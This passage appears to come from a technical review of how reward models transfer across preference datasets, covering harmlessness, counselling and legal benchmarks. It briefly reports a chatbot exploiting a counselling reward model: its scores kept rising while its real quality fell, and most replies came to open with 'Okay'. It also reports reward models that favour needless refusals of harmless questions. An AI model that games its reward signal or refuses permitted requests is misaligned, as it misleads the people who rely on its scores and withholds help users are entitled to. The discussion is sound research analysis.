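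That split bears on the question of a shared core. If larger models were simply better at identifying good answers, the gaps should have shrunk on all three tests. Larger models may have learned something like GPT-4's standard, since a lot of recent training text comes from chatbots. Or a judge that follows four written criteria may be easier to predict than a crowd. Both explanations are guesses, and the small models' more limited training data may account for some of the difference.

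Reward models trained on a different dataset also do worse at picking the best response, at least in one small check. Le and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama reward models on a weaker model's labels and had them pick the best of four UltraFeedback responses, where random choice would be right 25% of the time. The model trained on UltraFeedback picked the best response 53.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for the model trained on HelpSteer3 and 44.2% for the one trained on Anthropic Helpful. These gaps of eight or nine points are slightly larger than the gaps of six or seven points in pairwise accuracy.

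### Harmlessness and the reversed result

Here are the same figures for harmlessness, again for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Harmless | Tested on PKU | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5 | 92.6 (−3.4) | 90.2 (0.8) |
| PKU | 64.9 (7.7) | 89.3 | 81.2 (9.9) |
| RAIL | 70.2 (2.3) | 96.5 (−7.2) | 91.1 |

On the PKU test, the model trained on PKU scored lowest. The order was the same for Qwen3-8B, which scored 95.3% after training on RAIL, 93.2% after Anthropic Harmless and 88.1% after PKU. A negative gap like this, in which training on other datasets beats training on the test's own dataset, reflects well on those other datasets and is different from negative transfer.

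The asymmetry is also largest here. PKU is easy to score well on but a poor dataset to learn from. Moving from PKU to RAIL lowered the score by 9.9 points, while moving from RAIL to PKU raised it by 7.2.

Averaged over both model families, the harmlessness gap is 2.0 points, but the four negative gaps on PKU's test lower that average. Without that test, the gap is 5.9 points, which is still smaller than the helpfulness gap but suggests that harmlessness transfers only somewhat better.

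### Why PKU's own data does worst on PKU's test

The number of training pairs does not explain the reversal, because the best model on PKU's test was trained on the smallest dataset. RAIL has 7,862 pairs, PKU has 26,874 and Anthropic Harmless has 42,254.

The variety of prompts may matter more. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) lists an early release of PKU-SafeRLHF with 26,874 pairs drawn from 6,975 prompts. If Le and colleagues used that release, as the matching count suggests, each prompt appears about four times in the data, which they went through three times. A model could then have memorised the labels for particular prompts instead of learning a rule. This is conjecture, because no one has trained on a more varied PKU sample of the same size.

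Better evidence that PKU's test pairs are easy comes from the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 93.6% on them after training on half of RAIL, fewer than 4,000 pairs. It beat the 8-billion-parameter model trained on PKU. A small model can therefore learn to tell the better answers from the worse ones in this test using a small amount of data from a different dataset.

Refusal is a plausible candidate. For its current release, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write most of the prompts, which were designed to draw out 19 kinds of harm. When someone asks for the most effective poison, the safer answer is usually a refusal. A reward model that simply scores refusals higher would do well on such prompts.

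Anthropic's harmlessness data does seem to teach reward models to favour refusals. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a reward model trained on it that rewarded refusals to harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. A second reward model, kept out of training, penalised the same refusals. The problem did not appear on BeaverTails, a sibling of PKU-SafeRLHF, because its prompts are harmful and refusing is right. So 92.6% on PKU's test may partly reflect a crude preference for refusals, which works there but would work badly on ordinary questions. The problem could be widespread, since *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) counts more than 200 models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Still, Le and colleagues did not report results for refusals separately, so the link to their transfer figures is a guess.

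Easy test pairs explain why the outside models score so high, but not why training on PKU's own data gives lower scores. Errors in PKU's training labels could explain that, since replacing them with machine-made labels improved accuracy, which would be surprising if the originals were accurate. Models trained on a weaker model's labels for PKU prompts scored 90.8% on PKU's test, against 89.3% for the model trained on the original gold labels. Another labelling method, in which the larger model first wrote out reasons based on stated principles, gave 93.9%.

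Other evidence counts against label noise as the explanation. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a tool called Cleanlab to flag suspicious labels, which made up 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF and 39% of Anthropic's combined helpfulness and harmlessness data. If noise were the explanation, Anthropic's data should have been the worse training source.

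The 39% is probably much too high as an error rate. The method examines each response separately, while Anthropic's labels only record that a response was preferred to one other. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited Anthropic's test pairs more closely, checking the 450 most suspicious of 8,552 and confirming 191 errors. Repairing or removing them raised a model's measured accuracy from 68.5% to 69.2%. The audit will have missed some errors, but it gives no reason to think that bad labels explain most of the gap between 70% and 100%. In many of these pairs, the two responses are probably close in quality.

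A model trained on RAIL agreed with 96.5% of the PKU test labels, so very few of those labels can be random. If the same process produced the PKU training labels, they should be about as clean. The training labels could be the problem only if they differed systematically from the test labels, for instance because the two splits contain different kinds of pairs. Overfitting to a narrow set of prompts requires no such difference, so it is a somewhat better guess.

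RAIL and Anthropic Harmless transfer well to each other, but this may be because RAIL reuses Anthropic's conversations. Responsible AI Labs, the group behind RAIL, lists a dataset called RAIL-HH-10K, and "HH" is the usual abbreviation for Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. The RAIL set in this experiment has 9,722 pairs across its three splits, close to the 10K in that name, and its prompts and answers are about as long as Anthropic's. If RAIL does reuse the conversations, the small gaps between the two datasets are weak evidence of transfer to an unfamiliar domain. The reuse is inferred only from the name and these counts, and it would not explain the PKU result.

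### Several differences at once

The table below shows how the six datasets differ. Lengths are average token counts, and the fifth column gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer is the longer one.

| Dataset | Training pairs | Prompt length | Preferred answer length | Preferred answer longer | Basis of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 115,396 | 162 | 56 | 59% | One human choice between two answers |
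| HelpSteer3 | 17,708 | 565 | 389 | 56% | Graded preferences from several people |
| UltraFeedback | 53,748 | 182 | 275 | 56% | GPT-4 scores on several qualities |
| Anthropic Harmless | 42,254 | 149 | 38 | 43% | One human choice between two answers |
| PKU | 26,874 | 61 | 82 | 38% | Which answer is safer, judged by people with AI help |
| RAIL | 7,862 | 137 | 47 | 34% | Several responsible-AI criteria |

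Length doesn't explain the losses, because the experiment never crosses from helpfulness to harmlessness, and within each group all three datasets lean the same way on length. A habit of favouring long or short answers would therefore carry over, and might even make transfer look better than it is. Length would matter more between the groups. A model that learned to prefer longer answers from HelpSteer3, where they win 56% of the time, would be badly prepared for RAIL, where they win 34%.

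Differences in typical answer length are consistent with some of the gaps but not others. HelpSteer3's preferred answers are about seven times as long as Anthropic Helpful's, and the largest helpfulness gaps are between those two datasets. UltraFeedback's answers are about five times as long as Anthropic's, yet models trained on Anthropic Helpful lost only 5.8 points (Llama) and 2.2 points (Qwen) when tested on UltraFeedback. Models trained on UltraFeedback lost more on HelpSteer3, 8.1 points (Llama) and 9.5 points (Qwen), even though those two datasets are much closer in length.

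Labelling policy could matter at least as much, and it varies even within PKU-SafeRLHF. For part of this dataset, annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately. Ji and colleagues give the example of a question about poisons, where one response begins to explain and the other declines. Annotators judged the first more helpful and the second safer, and they preferred the refusal when they had to give a single overall verdict. The prompt and responses are the same in each case, so this is purely criterion shift, and a researcher can introduce it by reading the wrong column of the dataset.

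The safer of two answers may still be unsafe. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 PKU pairs and report that 82% of the chosen answers were harmful. Ji and colleagues' own annotation marks only about half of all answers in the dataset as unsafe, so the two groups evidently used different thresholds for harm or examined different subsets. In Anthropic's combined data, GPT-4o-mini judged 87% of the rejected answers safe, which is less surprising because many of those pairs are about helpfulness. A model trained on PKU may therefore learn to rank degrees of harm, whereas many pairs in Anthropic's data contain two acceptable answers.

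*CourtGuard* (2026) found the same kind of disagreement when it relabelled PKU-SafeRLHF under a stricter policy. Most of the changed labels were for borderline answers that gave harm-related facts in a neutral tone. Neither set of labels is simply mistaken, because PKU's annotators look at whether the response itself neutralises the risk, whereas the stricter policy counts information that could help someone cause harm as unsafe.

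*RAIL in the Wild* (2025), which Le and colleagues cite for the RAIL dataset, scores text on qualities such as fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. It is hard to explain by policy alone why a reward model trained on this broader standard predicts PKU's safety verdicts better than one trained on PKU's own data. The result fits better with easy test pairs, on which almost any sensible standard gives the same answer.

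Le and colleagues say that their experiment does not separate these causes, because prompts, responses, annotation methods and preference policies may all change together when the dataset changes. They also do not claim that changes in the models' internal representations, which their method targets, are the only reason for the losses. A test could separate the causes by keeping the pairs fixed and swapping the labels, as PKU's two verdicts on each pair allow, or by keeping the labelling rules fixed and swapping the prompts.

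### Transfer loss and weak-label loss

Developers who borrow a dataset often borrow machine-made labels too, which adds a second possible source of error. Le and colleagues worked out how much each source contributes.

They trained a small reward model (the 1-billion-parameter Llama or the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen) on gold labels from half of the source dataset. The small model then labelled the other half, giving each pair a probability instead of a flat verdict, and an 8-billion-parameter student learned from those labels. For a source S and a target T, write

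- G(T, T) for the accuracy on T of a large model trained on T's gold labels,
- G(S, T) for the accuracy on T of a large model trained on S's gold labels,
- W(S, T) for the accuracy on T of the student trained on weak labels from S.

The student's total shortfall on the target is G(T, T) − W(S, T), which splits into two parts:

G(T, T) − W(S, T) = [G(T, T) − G(S, T)] + [G(S, T) − W(S, T)].

The first bracket is the transfer gap, the loss from changing datasets even with gold labels. The second is the extra loss from weak labels. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, 18.2 points below the 72.6% scored by a model trained on Anthropic's gold labels. The change of dataset accounted for 11.7 points of this gap and the weak labels for 6.6, which don't sum exactly to 18.2 because of rounding.

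That case is unusually bad. Over all 24 combinations of source, target and model family, the transfer gap averages 5.22 points and the weak-label loss averages 1.15. Adding a term that rewards confident predictions from the student reduced the average weak-label loss to 1.05. The method that labels by stated principles did very well on PKU's test, but its weak-label loss averaged 2.83.

In nine of the 24 combinations, the student trained on weak labels did slightly better on the target than the model trained on gold labels. One possible reason is that a small model's softened labels leave out some of the source dataset's quirks, which would not have carried over anyway. The average transfer gap of 5.22 points includes the four negative gaps on PKU's test. Without that test, the average is 7.4 points.

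A developer who borrows a dataset would usually recover about a point by getting better labels for the same source pairs, but most of the loss would remain. Representation anchoring, the training method that Le and colleagues propose, reduced the average weak-label loss to 0.23 points. The transfer gap was still 5.22 points, because it is the difference between two models trained on gold labels and does not depend on how the student was trained. A student can make up for it only by outperforming the gold-trained source model on the target.

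## Counselling: adding specialist comparisons to a general dataset

When general comparisons leave a reward model weak in a specialist field, a developer can add comparisons from that field. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the model learns from the new data beyond what it learns from the general data, and on whether it gets worse in other areas. Counselling is a useful test case because researchers have trained the same base models on general data, counselling data and a mixture of the two.

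### Four personas played by ChatGPT

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, ran an early version of this test with simulated specialists. They took 13,000 general questions and had ChatGPT answer each one as a researcher, a corporate manager, a talk-show host and a poet. They treated the researcher's answer as the best in the academic domain, the manager's as the best in the business domain, and so on.

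Nobody compared the answers, so the labels record only which persona wrote each one. All the domains share the same prompts and responses, so this is almost purely criterion shift. But the criterion is mostly tone of voice, which is a small part of what a real specialist looks for.

Cheng and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on about 91,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then fine-tuned a copy on each of four domains. Average accuracy was 83.1%, against 77.9% for models that skipped the general stage. Adding two more general datasets to the first stage did not help further, with an average of 82.2%. It is a little surprising that comparisons from Anthropic's crowdworkers help a model recognise a poet's response. Perhaps the general stage mainly gave the model practice at turning text into a score, which the domain stage may have been too brief to provide, as it was a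 single pass through the data at a low learning rate. A longer domain stage would have tested this explanation.

The fine-tuned models kept most of their general ability. Their accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness test was 73.0% before the domain stage and 70.3% to 72.7% after it. Models that skipped the general stage scored only 53% to 55% on the same test, so they learned almost nothing about helpfulness from the personas. Cheng and colleagues also recommend protecting general preferences by adding a text-prediction objective, as Askell and colleagues had done. At the small weight they favour, this objective changed the final helpfulness scores by 0.3 points or less.

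In a fifth set, the preferred answer was the one that originally came with the question, written by an older OpenAI model. Training on this set reduced accuracy on a general test scored by GPT-4 from 90.8% to 33.1%, but hardly changed accuracy on Anthropic's harmlessness test. The GPT-4 test draws on the same bank of questions, and the new preference evidently conflicted with GPT-4's. Fine-tuning on a domain can therefore reverse general preferences where the two standards conflict, and leave them largely unchanged elsewhere.

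### How PsyCoPref ranks counselling replies

Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, built PsyCoPref, a preference dataset for counselling. It starts from 26,483 messages in which people describe their problems, covering 42 topics that include anxiety, caregiving and domestic violence. Most of the messages come from public counselling datasets.

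Working with specialists in social work and psychiatry, Zhang and colleagues wrote seven principles for a good reply:

- It shows empathy and validates the client's feelings.
- It responds to this client's situation and avoids stock phrases.
- It is clear and concise.
- It avoids harmful or distressing content.
- It encourages the client to explore their own thoughts and feelings.
- It supports the client's autonomy and confidence.
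- It suits the client's stage of change, for example by not pressing a plan on someone who is still undecided.

For each message, Zhang and colleagues drew four language models at random from a pool of 20 and prompted each to reply as a psychotherapist. GPT-4o then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on each of the seven principles, and the average became the reply's overall score. Two replies formed a training pair if their overall scores differed by at least one point, which gave 34,329 pairs. For the test set, they held out 3,291 messages and paired only the highest-scoring reply to each message with the lowest-scoring one, again requiring a gap of at least one point, which left 2,324 pairs.

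Two professional psychotherapists checked 200 pairs. They agreed with each other on 87% and with GPT-4o's labels on 92% and 85%.

Zhang and colleagues describe the first four principles as basic requirements for an AI, and the last three as marks of good counselling. All seven count equally, so more than half of the overall score depends on qualities that a general dataset might also reward. The criterion shift from general helpfulness is therefore moderate by design.

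### General reward models and prompted judges

The table gives pairwise accuracy on the PsyCoPref test. Zhang and colleagues told the prompted judges that the two responses came from psychotherapists and asked which was better, without mentioning the seven principles.

| Model | How it came to judge | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Trained on general comparisons | 57.9 |
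| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Trained on general comparisons | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Trained on general comparisons | 87.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Prompted | 80.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Prompted | 88.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trained on HelpSteer2 | 81.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trained on PsyCoPref | 97.8 |

The smaller Skywork model started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and it scored 22 points below the same kind of model with a one-line prompt. So the base model already had much of the knowledge needed to rank these replies, but general preference training produced a score that didn't use it. The Skywork model also assigned high probabilities to its wrong choices. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its predicted probabilities, was 0.379, while giving every pair a 50% chance would have scored 0.25. It seems to have ranked the replies by something that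 had little to do with the labels.

Preference training doesn't have to do this. A Llama model of the same size trained on HelpSteer2 did slightly better than the prompted one, and the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model came within a point of its prompted counterpart. The problem must come from the particular data or training recipe, and general benchmarks did little to reveal it. Zhang and colleagues chose all three reward models because they ranked near the top of RewardBench, where *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a score of 94.1 for the Nemotron model, the best at the time. A developer considering an existing reward model could at least check, on a few hundred preference pairs from the target domain, that it beats its own prompted base model.

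General reward models do better on a later benchmark, *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It draws on 118 real and simulated courses of cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking therapy. The preferred reply is what the counsellor said in the case material. The rejected one comes from a language model instructed to include a subtle fault, such as judging the client or leaving them without hope. A trained reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B scored highest, at 86.5%, and GPT-4o-mini with a prompt scored 83.7%.

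The Skywork recipe again did badly on Llama. Its second-generation model scored 83.7% when built on Qwen3-8B but 73.1% on Llama-3.1-8B, lower than even the version built on Qwen3-0.6B. The base model evidently has a large effect on how well general preferences transfer. A weakness of the benchmark is that the preferred and rejected replies come from different kinds of writers, so a model may gain or lose accuracy just by scoring one kind of prose higher.

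Zhou and colleagues also had models pick the counsellor's reply from among five, and the best trained model's accuracy fell to 67.0%. They interpret such falls as a sign that models handle several flawed alternatives poorly. But part of the fall is expected, because the model has to beat four alternatives instead of one. A model that beats one alternative 86.5% of the time would beat all four only 56% of the time if its errors were independent.

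Giving three prompted judges material on cognitive behavioural therapy raised their pairwise accuracy by 1.8 to 4.4 points, but showing them two example comparisons lowered it by 1.0 to 2.9 points.

### Mixing HelpSteer2 with PsyCoPref

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on HelpSteer2 alone and on HelpSteer2 plus all of PsyCoPref. In a second experiment, they held the total at 10,000 comparisons and varied only the proportion from each dataset.

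| Training data | Base model | Counselling accuracy (%) | RewardBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3B | 81.6 | 83.6 |
| HelpSteer2 + PsyCoPref | Llama 3B | 97.6 | 86.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 8B | 81.7 | 86.6 |
| HelpSteer2 + PsyCoPref | Llama 8B | 97.5 | 87.2 |
| 10,000 from HelpSteer2 | Llama 8B | 85.5 | 88.8 |
| 5,000 from each | Llama 8B | 95.8 | 89.6 |
| 10,000 from PsyCoPref | Llama 8B | 96.3 | 74.5 |

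In the first experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on general data alone got about two-thirds of the way from guessing to the 97.8% it reached with PsyCoPref alone. With the specialist comparisons added to the general data, it scored only 0.5 points lower in counselling than with PsyCoPref alone, and the large model scored only 0.3 points lower.

But the merged dataset is several times larger than HelpSteer2, so its advantage could have come from the amount of data. The second experiment rules that out for counselling, because it kept the total at 10,000 comparisons. Replacing half of the general comparisons with counselling ones raised counselling accuracy by 10.3 points, to 95.8%. Replacing all of them raised it only slightly further, to 96.3%. Neither experiment added fewer than 5,000 counselling comparisons, which is still far more than most specialist fields have.

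The general data matters too. The model trained only on counselling scored 74.5% on RewardBench, well above chance but 14 points below the model trained only on HelpSteer2. Half of the general data was enough to close that gap.

Zhang and colleagues go further and conclude that counselling comparisons improve general judgement, but the evidence for this is thinner. On RewardBench, mixing added 2.5 points for the small model, 0.6 for the large one and 0.8 in the fixed-size experiment. Yet the two 8-billion-parameter models trained only on HelpSteer2 differ by 2.2 points on RewardBench and 3.8 on counselling, perhaps because they saw slightly different samples or settings. When two nearly identical set-ups differ that much, gains of 0.6 or 0.8 are weak evidence of improvement. The small model's gain is more promising but needs repeated runs. There is good evidence that specialist data did not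 harm general accuracy as long as enough general data stayed in the mix.

They attribute the gain to two things that PsyCoPref teaches and general data lacks. The first is awareness of hidden risk. Given a question about performing an appendectomy on a spouse at home, the model trained with PsyCoPref preferred a sympathetic refusal, while the general model often preferred replies that complied. The second is emotional intelligence. Given a request to expand the sentence "It changed my life", the PsyCoPref model preferred a heartfelt expansion to a generic, repetitive one.

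Both explanations are plausible. If they are right, the gains should appear in RewardBench's safety and chat sections but not in maths and code. Scores by section would make this easy to check, but Zhang and colleagues give only examples. GPT-4o's labels could also have helped simply by adding clean comparisons with large differences in quality.

### What 98% accuracy measures

An accuracy near 98% is unusual for a human-centred task, and the way Zhang and colleagues built the test accounts for much of it. GPT-4o scored the training and test replies by the same procedure, so a reward model can gain accuracy by learning patterns peculiar to GPT-4o's scoring. The same 20 language models also wrote the replies in both sets, and some were much more likely than others to have their replies chosen. A reward model could therefore gain accuracy by recognising which model wrote a reply.

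The test pairs are also easy to judge. Nearly 30% of the held-out messages produced no test pair, because the best and worst of the four replies scored within a point of each other. A developer who draws several replies from one good chatbot and keeps the best will mostly be choosing between replies that are similarly close.

The therapists agreed with GPT-4o's labels 88.5% of the time on average, which limits what the top scores can show. If that rate held on the test pairs, the counselling model, which matched 97.8% of the labels, would agree with a therapist on between 86% and 91% of the pairs, depending on how often its errors coincide with the therapist's disagreements. The Nemotron model, which matched 87.3%, could agree with a therapist on anywhere from 76% to 99%. The counselling model therefore predicts GPT-4o's labels ten points better than the best general model, but it may not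 predict therapists' judgements any better.

Labels from practising clinicians seem much harder to predict. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) used a private counselling reward model that was trained on about 30,000 samples derived from clinical psychologists' annotations and reached 78.5% on its own test set. The datasets differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap from 98% is consistent with the view that PsyCoPref's test is easy.

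That reward model could also be exploited, despite its specialist labels. When Baldo and colleagues trained a chatbot on its scores alone, the scores kept rising, but results on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health conversations, climbed to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of replies opened with "Okay". The researchers then added about 15,000 preference pairs aimed at the faults they had found, but test accuracy did not change and the chatbot exploited mostly new faults.

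It is also unclear how well GPT-4o can stand in for a clinician. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four language-model judges, including GPT-4o, with three clinical experts on 1,000 conversations. The judges scored too generously. They were reliable on guidance and informativeness, less precise on empathy, and in some cases unreliable on safety and relevance. Inflating all scores equally does not affect which of two replies a judge prefers, but missing a safety problem that only one reply has can change the preference. *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that model judges overlooked safety concerns that human professionals flagged.

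Clinicians do not always agree with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses with a shared rubric after a joint practice session. Only about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the responses. In interviews, one psychiatrist put avoiding harm first, another considered whether the person would keep seeking help, and the third looked for cultural context and a plain reminder that the user was talking to an AI.

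Differences in the tasks help explain why PsyCoPref's two therapists nevertheless reached 87% agreement. A comparison removes the effect of one rater being stricter than another, and PsyCoPref keeps only pairs with a clear gap. In *CounselBench*, where 100 professionals agreed well, the answers also varied widely in quality, from an average of 2.60 out of 5 for therapists on a public forum to 4.29 for Llama 3.3. Professionals seem to agree on which replies are clearly poor. Their differences over priorities would show up in close pairs, which PsyCoPref leaves out.

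The strongest evidence that PsyCoPref's labels capture something therapists value comes from a chatbot trained with them. Zhang and colleagues used the PsyCoPref reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama chatbot. GPT-4o preferred the chatbot's replies to GPT-4o's own 87% of the time, or 77% when both had to keep to a similar length. GPT-4o's judgments partly repeat the training signal, but the therapists also compared 200 pairs of replies and clearly preferred the trained chatbot's. No one trained the same chatbot with the HelpSteer2 reward model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depended on counselling comparisons.

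### Warmth as part of the criterion

A reward model's preference for warm replies may reflect a bias towards flattery or politeness, but in counselling it is partly correct, because empathy is one of the seven principles and several others reward an encouraging manner. The professionals in *CounselBench* gave Llama 3.3 the highest marks for empathy and overall quality. However, they also flagged 14% of its answers for medical advice that only a licensed professional should give, about twice the rate for the other two chatbots. A reward model that favours warmth would choose the answers they rated highest without penalising this fault.

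In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a client describes fears that strangers are poisoning them and that relatives will kill them, and suspects something more than anxiety. The preferred reply acknowledges the distress at greater length and invites the client to explore it, while the other is more general. Neither suggests a psychiatric assessment, so the replies differ almost entirely in manner.

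The paired replies in PsyCoPref's test differ widely in quality, and the better reply is usually also the warmer one. The test therefore cannot distinguish a reward model that scores the quality of counselling from one that mostly scores its tone. Testing on pairs of equally warm replies, only one of which is clinically sound, would reveal the difference.

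## Law: when general comparisons help and when they do not

A layperson can judge much of what makes a counselling reply good, such as whether it is kind and clear, but legal answers are harder for them to judge. They can find some faults by comparing the answer with the statute it relies on, but they need legal knowledge to spot others, such as a badly misjudged prison sentence. General comparisons might teach a reward model to check an answer against a text without teaching it to judge whether a prison sentence is appropriate.

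Two studies from September and October 2026 come close to testing these abilities separately, and both benchmarks are called LegalRewardBench. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël et al., 2026) tests whether a model prefers answers that a supplied legal text supports, and prefers a refusal when the text is insufficient. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou et al., 2026) tests whether a model ranks answers to Chinese legal tasks as people with legal training do.

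### Building pairs from a criminal law manual

Franzone and colleagues work with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds passages and a language model uses them to answer a question. An answer is grounded if the passages support it. If the passages don't contain the necessary information, the model should abstain from answering.

They started from 100 expert-written questions about the Victorian Criminal Charge Book, a manual of criminal law from the Australian state of Victoria, each with a supporting passage and a reference answer. For each question, they assembled six sets of ten passages. Three sets contained the supporting passage and nine distractors, and three contained only distractors, with everything on the same topic removed. They picked distractors at random, by keyword search or by similarity of meaning, so some looked relevant.

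Each of four language models responded to every question in every set, for a total of 2,400 responses. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled whether each response attempted an answer. If it did, the model also labelled whether the passages supported the answer, whether the conclusion matched the reference answer, and whether the response included the essential conditions. To compare two responses, Franzone and colleagues checked these labels in order and preferred the response that did better on the first label where the two differed. When the supporting passage was missing, they compared only whether each response abstained. Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 produced a winner.

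In one pair, the question is whether a judge must excuse a juror who knows the accused. According to the passage, the court may excuse a juror who cannot be impartial. The preferred response is that the court may excuse the juror but does not have to, and the rejected response is that the context is insufficient.

The choice between answering and abstaining decided the preference in 957 of the 1,220 pairs. Support from the passages decided 169, the correctness of the legal conclusion 56, and completeness 38. The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether a model abstains when it should and whether the passages support its answer, and it tests legal correctness very little. Labels from three other language models led to the same preference in 92% of pairs, but no lawyer checked the labels.

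### General grounding pairs against legal pairs

Franzone and colleagues trained language models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones. They then scored each response by the probability the model assigned to it, so these reward models have no scoring layer.

Their general comparisons came from ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs covering when to refuse, faithfulness to the source, completeness and conciseness. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (*Does Context Matter?*, 2025) built it mainly from Wikipedia, web search results, news and StackExchange, and none of its listed domains is law. The table shows pairwise accuracy on Franzone and colleagues' legal benchmark. The Ministral-8B figures are averages over three training runs.

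| Training comparisons | Gemma 2-2B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 | 59.3 |
| General grounding pairs | 66.4 | 67.6 |
| Legal pairs | 63.6 | 61.9 |
| General and legal pairs | 65.7 | 66.0 |
| Length-balanced legal pairs | 81.1 | 81.8 |
| General and length-balanced legal pairs | 81.4 | 84.9 |

Training on general pairs raised Ministral's accuracy by 8.3 points, while training on the original legal pairs raised it by only 2.6. Adding those legal pairs to the general ones lowered accuracy slightly. Franzone and colleagues conclude that checking answers against evidence is partly a general skill, which seems right. But the comparison isn't entirely fair to the legal data, because it used 1,600 general training pairs and only 940 legal ones. Xu and colleagues had also kept preferred and rejected responses similar in length, except in the pairs about conciseness.

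The general pairs were also labeled by nearly the same criterion as the legal ones, because Franzone and colleagues adapted their labels from Xu and colleagues' scheme. Moving to law therefore changes the prompts and responses far more than it changes the criterion.

Ordinary preference data is much less useful here, and may do harm. Xu and colleagues tested judges on questions that the supplied text could not answer. They counted a verdict as correct only if the judge reached it with the responses in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. A prompted Llama-3.1-8B chose the justified refusal 43.2% of the time, while Selene, a judge fine-tuned from the same model, chose it 26.4% of the time. Xu and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning judges makes them favour responses with substance. In Franzone and colleagues' tests on such questions, a Skywork reward model trained on general comparisons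 chose the justified refusal only 2% of the time.

### How length distorts the scores

A language model assigns a probability to each token of a response in turn. The log-probability of the whole response is the sum

log P(response) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T,

where T is the number of tokens. No term can be above zero, so each extra token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. Suppose a refusal has 11 tokens, each with a probability of 0.6, and an answer has 94 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8. The refusal scores −5.6 and the answer −21.0. The refusal wins, although the model finds every token of the answer more likely.

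DPO's objective compares each log-probability with the model's value before training, which cancels much of this handicap. Franzone and colleagues leave out this comparison when they compute their test score. They use the plain sum on the general benchmark, as earlier work did. On the legal benchmark they divide the sum by T, which in the example gives −0.51 for the refusal and −0.22 for the answer.

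Averaging corrects the test score but not the training, which still uses sums. In the original legal pairs where answering is right, the answer averages 94 tokens and the rejected refusal 11. Where abstaining is right, the refusal averages 12 tokens and the rejected answer 104. Small changes to each token of a long answer add up to a large change in its total. Training can therefore widen the margin on many pairs by making long answers slightly more or less probable, without teaching the model when the passages are sufficient. This would explain why the original legal pairs added so little, though Franzone and colleagues did not test this directly.

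Their remedy, length-balanced augmentation, has a language model rewrite the short side of each lopsided pair:

- A needless refusal becomes a confident answer of two or three sentences, written from general knowledge without regard to the passages.
- A justified refusal becomes two or three sentences on why the passages are insufficient and what other sources would help.
- A bare "No" in a completeness pair becomes a brief answer that is still incomplete.

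With the rewritten pairs, Ministral's accuracy rose from 61.9% to 81.8%, and general pairs on top of them took it to 84.9%.

### The rewritten test pairs

Franzone and colleagues rewrote the test pairs in the same way as the training pairs, as their appendix shows. This casts doubt on most of the gain, because a model can learn to recognize signs of the rewriting in the training pairs and then detect them in the test pairs.

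The rewriting also changes what the pairs measure. In half of the original pairs, the rejected response was a refusal even though the passages contained the answer. The rejected response in those pairs is now an answer from memory, so the instructions leave no pair in which refusing is the mistake. A model that always preferred refusals would make no errors over when to abstain, but it would be useless to a lawyer. Some of the answers from memory may also be legally correct, since the instructions don't require them to be wrong.

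In the evaluation set, 242 of the 280 pairs belong to the two groups with rewritten refusals. A model could get all 242 right by preferring any refusal and marking down confident answers that ignore the passages. That alone would give 86% accuracy, about the same as the best reported result. Only seven pairs depend on whether the legal conclusion is correct.

The rewriter was the original Ministral-8B, so the trained model may have learned to recognise its own prose. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma gained almost as much.

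The general grounding benchmark contains no rewritten pairs, so it gives some idea of how much of the gain is real. Ministral scored 73.7% on it after training on general pairs and the original legal pairs, and averaged 72.0% over three runs with the rewritten legal pairs. The rewriting added about 19 points on the legal test and nothing on the general one, which suggests the model mostly learned features of the rewritten pairs.

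The test was also small. The 84.9% accuracy was measured on 124 validation pairs and 156 test pairs combined. On the 156 test pairs alone, accuracy rose from 56.4% to 91.7%. If the two results describe the same training run, as the matching settings suggest, accuracy on the validation pairs was about 77%. Franzone and colleagues divided the data by question, so each set covers only about ten questions, and the 15-point gap between the sets shows how much accuracy depends on which questions they contain. The published 95% interval for the best model, 80.4% to 88.7%, treats the 280 pairs as independent and is therefore too narrow.

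The gain from general pairs alone is smaller but easier to believe, because that model was not trained on any rewritten pairs. Even so, the gain is about 23 pairs on a test in which refusals are never wrong.

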